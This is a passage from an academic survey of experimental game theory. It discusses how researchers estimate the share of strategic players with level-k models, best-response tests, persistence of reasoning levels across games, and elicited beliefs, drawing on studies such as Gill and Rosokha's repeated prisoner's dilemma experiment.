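Two control tasks rule out poor arithmetic as the cause of the failures and good memory as the cause of the successes. In the first, 30 people also had to respond to guesses displayed on their screens, and they got all but about five of 600 responses right. In the second, 20 people responded to random guesses by a computer and later had to repeat those responses, which followed no rule. None of them got 8 right, and the average was 3.9, compared with 8.5 in the main repeat task.

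### Were the unclassified players random?

In the best-response group, counting only people who fitted a known type gives a strategic share of 34% (26 of 76). The test gives 41%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 52%. The two shares are close partly because the five people who fitted a type but failed the test offset some of the ten who fitted none but passed. Known types covered about two thirds of the people who could best respond, but only 13 of the 31 who could repeat their guesses.

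If the unclassified people in the two groups were alike, about a fifth of them were strategic by this test. Another fifth followed a rule they could repeat but not respond to, and the remaining three fifths showed no sign of a fixed rule. Calling them all random would therefore be wrong for about two in five. The gap between 40% and 20% is only just statistically significant, so this split is rough.

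Guesses that are not the best response to any belief provide another check on the random type. Someone choosing uniformly at random would have made 7.4 such guesses on average, but the participants averaged 2.35. Even if uniform choice produced all of these, it would account for only about 32% of guesses, yet 70% of participants fitted no type. Of the 150 participants, 17 made six or more such guesses.

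Fragiadakis and colleagues looked for the rules used by the 28 people who passed one of the tests without fitting a type. One of these people multiplied the midpoint of their own range by their own target in 19 of the 20 games. This rule is precise but not strategic, because it ignores the partner. Two others often guessed what a level-1 partner would guess, apparently without multiplying it by their own target. They had thought about the partner, and both passed the best-response test. Eighteen of the 28 made guesses unrelated to anyone else's, so adding one new type to the model would not capture many of them.

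### What the test can miss

The cut-off of 8 games is hard for error-prone players to reach, because a game doesn't count if the player makes a mistake in either phase. Suppose a strategic player follows a rule in half of the games in each phase and errs in the rest. The player will follow it both times in about 5 of the 20 games, and has about a 10% chance of reaching 8. If the player follows the rule 70% of the time, the chance is about 85%. The test therefore misses many of the error-prone strategic players that an error model is meant to identify, so 41% may be too low.

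The test also assumes that people follow deterministic rules, which give the same guess every time. Someone who deliberately randomizes, as equilibrium requires in matching pennies, would fail it. Fragiadakis and colleagues suggest giving such players a randomizing device and asking them to set it to the same probabilities again. Players whose beliefs change between phases would also fail, and Friedman and Ward found that beliefs can vary considerably even without feedback.

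Passing the test does not prove that a person's original guesses were based on beliefs about the opponent. The instructions for the second phase describe exactly what the opponent will do, which may prompt people to think about an opponent they had ignored. One person who passed had simply chosen the lower limit in half of the original games.

This doubt matters most for level-1 players. Only five of the nine passed the best-response test, compared with all six level-2 and level-3 players and eight of the nine equilibrium players. The numbers are too small for a firm conclusion, but we would expect this pattern if some level-1 players were averaging out of habit, without any belief about their partner.

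The best-response task is useful for comparing groups because, unlike in the guessing contest, the right answer does not depend on what a person expects others to do. Women earned about one cent less per game than men in the best-response phase, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Does a person stay at the same level?

If a person's level of reasoning is a stable trait, an estimate of it from one game should predict that person's choices in another. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) tested this in *On the persistence of strategic sophistication*, using four "undercutting" games, shown as payoff tables, and six two-person guessing games. They estimated each person's level separately in every game.

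In the undercutting games, levels were moderately persistent, and people who reasoned more deeply than others in one game tended to do so in the next. In the guessing games, a person's level in one game did not predict their level in another. The overall distribution of levels also changed a lot between guessing games.

Participants in this experiment also matched the exact level-k predictions much less often than Costa-Gomes and Crawford's participants did in similar games. Georganas and colleagues think this is probably because the earlier participants received longer instructions and had to calculate best responses in a test before playing. If so, training can increase the estimated strategic share by teaching people to think the way the model describes.

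Other studies found more stability. Stahl and Wilson estimated people's types from nine games and checked them in three others. They counted 35 of 48 people as stable, but required only a 15% probability that a person still had the same type. In another set of 22 games, people's average level in the first half explained 37% of the variation in their average level in the second half.

A single choice is a noisy measure of someone's level, so a person may appear to change level only because of errors. Cooper, Fatas and colleagues, in *Consistent Depth of Reasoning in Level-k Models*, designed games in which each level responds to different changes in the payoffs. One set was a version of the traveller's dilemma with claims from 110 to 200 in steps of 10. Each player had their own bonus for making the lower claim, which was also their penalty for making the higher one. It was either 20 or 80:

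| Own bonus | Opponent's bonus | Level-1 claims | Level-2 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 160 or 170 | 150 or 160 |
| 20 | 80 | 160 or 170 | 110 |
| 80 | 20 | 110 | 150 or 160 |
| 80 | 80 | 110 | 110 |

(A level-1 player with a bonus of 20 expects to earn the same from 160 and 170. The level-2 player then claims 10 less than whichever they expect.)

Level-1 players expect a random opponent in all four versions, so only their own bonus affects their claim. Level-2 players expect a level-1 opponent, so only the opponent's bonus affects their claim. An analyst can look for these patterns without fitting an error model.

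Cooper and colleagues used three classes of games with this property. In any one class, only about 20% of people clearly followed the level-1 or level-2 pattern, and almost nobody followed the same pattern in all three classes. Confusion is unlikely to be the main reason, because people rarely chose a bid when another would always have done at least as well, even in a set of auctions at the end of the session, when they were presumably tired.

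Cooper and colleagues then fitted a model with noisy best responses to see whether errors could explain the inconsistency. The model included people who always used one level (an estimated 11%), people who drew a new level for each class of games (46%) and people who drew a new level for every game (43%). When the researchers removed the two types that switched levels, the estimated noise rose sharply and the distribution of levels shifted modestly upwards. A standard mixture model assumes that people keep the same type, so it will count some switching as error.

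### What switching means for the strategic share

Suppose 60% of choices are strategic in each of two games. If being strategic is a fixed trait, 60% of people are strategic in both games and 40% in neither. If each person instead has an independent 60% chance of being strategic in each game, 36% are strategic in both, 48% in only one and 16% in neither. An analyst with data from only one game would estimate 60% either way. Even if that estimate is accurate for that game, the analyst would learn little from it about how many people ever think about their opponents.

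The group's behaviour can be predictable even when individuals switch types. Cooper and colleagues estimated their model on four classes of games, and it predicted the distribution of choices well in the fifth. An analyst may therefore not need stable types to predict how common strategic choices will be in a similar game, but does need them to identify which people are strategic.

Switching between level-1 and level-2 changes the strategic share only if the analyst counts level-1 players as non-strategic. Otherwise, only moves into or out of level-0 change it. Fragiadakis and colleagues suggest that whether a person is strategic may be more stable than the person's level. This is plausible, because a strategic player has good reason to change level when they expect different opponents or a different kind of game. But the level-0 share varied widely between games in the team-message experiment,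 so whether a person is strategic is probably not fixed either.

### Asking players what they expect

The analyst can also ask people what they expect their opponents to do and check whether their choices respond to those expectations. In *S Equilibrium*, 141 people played games with three actions and stated their beliefs in every round. The researchers paid them in each round for either their choice or the accuracy of their stated belief, selected at random, to stop them from using one task to insure against losses in the other.

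Across 13 games, only 3.7% of the stated beliefs were ones the level-k model allows. The model allows very few. A level-1 player gives each of the opponent's three actions a probability of one third, and higher-level players are certain that the opponent will choose a particular action. Someone who is 90% sure of the opponent's action holds neither kind of belief, but may choose exactly as a level-2 player would. The low figure is strong evidence against the model's description of beliefs, but it does not imply that 96% of people were non-strategic.

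How often players act on their stated beliefs is more informative about the strategic share. Players chose the best response to their stated belief 63.8% of the time, the second-best action 25.6% and the worst 10.6%. If non-strategic players choose the best response a third of the time by chance and strategic players never err, the strategic share is (0.638 − 0.333)/(1 − 0.333) = 46%. If strategic players instead tremble at a rate of 0.3, the share is 65%. Asking for beliefs removes the need to assume what players expect, but the estimate still depends on the error model.

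The estimated share of strategic players also depends on the game. The rate of best responses ranged from 37% to 91% across the 13 games. Assuming no trembles, the same formula gives strategic shares from 6% to 87%.

In all 13 games, players' average beliefs differed significantly from average choices, contrary to QRE. But 78% of individual beliefs implied the action that was best against the opponents' actual choices. A player with such a belief can respond sensibly without being at any particular level or in equilibrium.

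People may not use their stated beliefs when they choose. In a 2008 study by Miguel Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker, people's stated beliefs implied more strategic sophistication than their choices did. Asking for beliefs may also prompt people to think about their opponents. Some experiments have found that this changes how people play, while others have found no effect. An experimenter can test for this effect by asking only a randomly selected half of the participants.

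### Choices and beliefs in a repeated game

In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) classified 394 students using both their choices and their beliefs. The students played 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In each round, two players chose whether to cooperate or defect, and there was a 75% chance of another round. Defecting always paid more in the current round but could provoke the other player to defect later.

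The students chose one of ten strategies for the whole game instead of deciding round by round. The strategies included "always defect" and "tit for tat" (start by cooperating, then copy the other player's last move). In the first and last games, the students also stated how likely they thought others were to choose each strategy.

In Gill and Rosokha's model, a level-1 player expects all ten strategies to be equally common, and a level-2 player expects others to use only strategies that a level-1 player might choose. Both choose a best response to their belief. The model allows for some error, measured as the fraction of the payoff that a person would lose by choosing the wrong strategy or reporting an inaccurate belief.

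With almost no tolerance, few people fit either level. With too much, nearly everyone fits both. Gill and Rosokha chose the tolerance that allowed them to assign the most people to exactly one level, which was 11.3% in the first game and 11.8% in the last:

| | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|
| Level-1 only | 15% | 8% |
| Level-2 only | 20% | 33% |
| Fits both | 35% | 26% |
| Fits neither | 31% | 34% |

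About 69% of people therefore fitted at least one level in the first game, while only 3.7% of beliefs were level-k beliefs in *S Equilibrium*. The percentages probably differ mainly because Gill and Rosokha accepted beliefs near a level's prediction and allowed level-2 players to expect a mixture of strategies. They also first measured beliefs before anyone had played an opponent, whereas *S Equilibrium* collected beliefs over 7 or 15 rounds with feedback, so people had time to learn that their opponents weren't random.

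Choosing the tolerance that classifies the most people is convenient, but it doesn't estimate how much people actually err. Gill and Rosokha did check that their main results held with other tolerances. Students with higher scores on a reasoning test were more likely to be level-2, and level-2 became more common with experience. That increase may not reflect deeper reasoning, since after 24 games people had seen how others behaved and could form similar beliefs from memory.

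Beliefs matter here because players at different levels can choose the same strategy. When cooperation paid little, "always defect" was a good response both to random opponents and to opponents who always defected. Gill and Rosokha describe one student who chose it and was certain that others would too. They classified this student as level-2, although the choice alone would also have fitted level-1.

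One student who fitted neither level chose "always defect" and expected half of the others to do the same and half to play a version of tit for tat that punishes each defection twice. With that belief, always defecting earns 112.5 points on average, more than any of the other nine strategies. The student therefore chose the best response to a stated belief, which is strategic by the definition used here. The "neither" group probably includes some non-strategic players, but its size doesn't measure how many there are. Only people in this group chose to cooperate unconditionally when cooperation paid least, or to defect unconditionally when cooperation paid most.

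The level-1 group has the opposite problem. In the first game, the largest cluster of similar beliefs contained 56 people and centred on a probability of exactly 10% for each strategy. Some of them may have expected their opponents to choose at random, but someone with no idea what others would do might give the same answer. If that person then chose a strategy that does well on average, they would look like a level-1 player without having formed a belief.

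A more general measure is how well people responded to their own beliefs, whether or not those beliefs fit any level. In the first game, about half of the students chose a strategy that earned at least 95% of the best possible payoff given their stated belief, and about a quarter chose the best strategy exactly.

### Do players realize that they are in a game?

A person can know the rules and want to earn as much as possible, yet not realize that the outcome depends on what other people decide. In *Who knows it is a game?*, Fehr and Huck (2016) call this realization strategic awareness. Someone who has it understands that they must form beliefs about others' actions. Fehr and Huck ran a guessing contest, tested participants' cognitive ability and asked them what they believed about others' ability.

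The working-paper version of *Who knows it is a game?* reports a threshold in ability. People below it chose numbers from the whole range, and their choices were unrelated to how able they thought the others were. People above it avoided numbers over 50, and their choices depended strongly on what they believed about the others' ability.

Responding to beliefs about others is a better sign of strategic thinking than choosing a low number, which a person can do by habit. But the evidence is correlational, and people below the threshold may have been less interested or worse at estimating ability. A level-1 player with a fixed belief that others choose at random would also appear unresponsive.

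Georganas and colleagues had each person play the same games against three opponents: a randomly selected participant, the highest scorer on a set of quizzes and the lowest scorer. Some people changed their choices against the highest scorer, but neither their own quiz scores nor their estimated levels predicted who would. Those who did not change may still have been strategic. If they thought a clever opponent would expect them to reason very little, they had no reason to expect that opponent to play differently.

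Another way to detect strategic thinking is to watch how people's choices change as they think. Agranov, Caplin and Tergiman did this over three minutes in a guessing contest. According to Fragiadakis and colleagues, Agranov and her coauthors classed about 57% of people as strategic. These people's choices averaged about 34 and fell over time, while the other 43% averaged about 50 throughout.

People may also misread the game form, meaning how their choices lead to outcomes and payoffs. Georganas and colleagues changed the payoffs in a guessing game so that one choice was best whatever the opponent did. Anyone best responding to any belief would then have made that choice, but very few people did, and the overall pattern of choices did not change significantly. Many of the others had misread the payoffs or were following a rule that did not involve best responses.

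An experimenter can help separate these problems by showing people what the opponent will do. When Fragiadakis and colleagues did this, almost everyone chose the best response, so failures in their main task probably did not come from misreading the payoffs. In a 2010 auction experiment by Asen Ivanov, Dan Levin and Muriel Niederle, however, people bid against a computer that copied their own earlier bidding. They could see those earlier bids but generally still did not best respond to them. Poor choices in a game like that are weak evidence that people failed to think about their opponents, because they may have thought about them and been unable to work out the best response.
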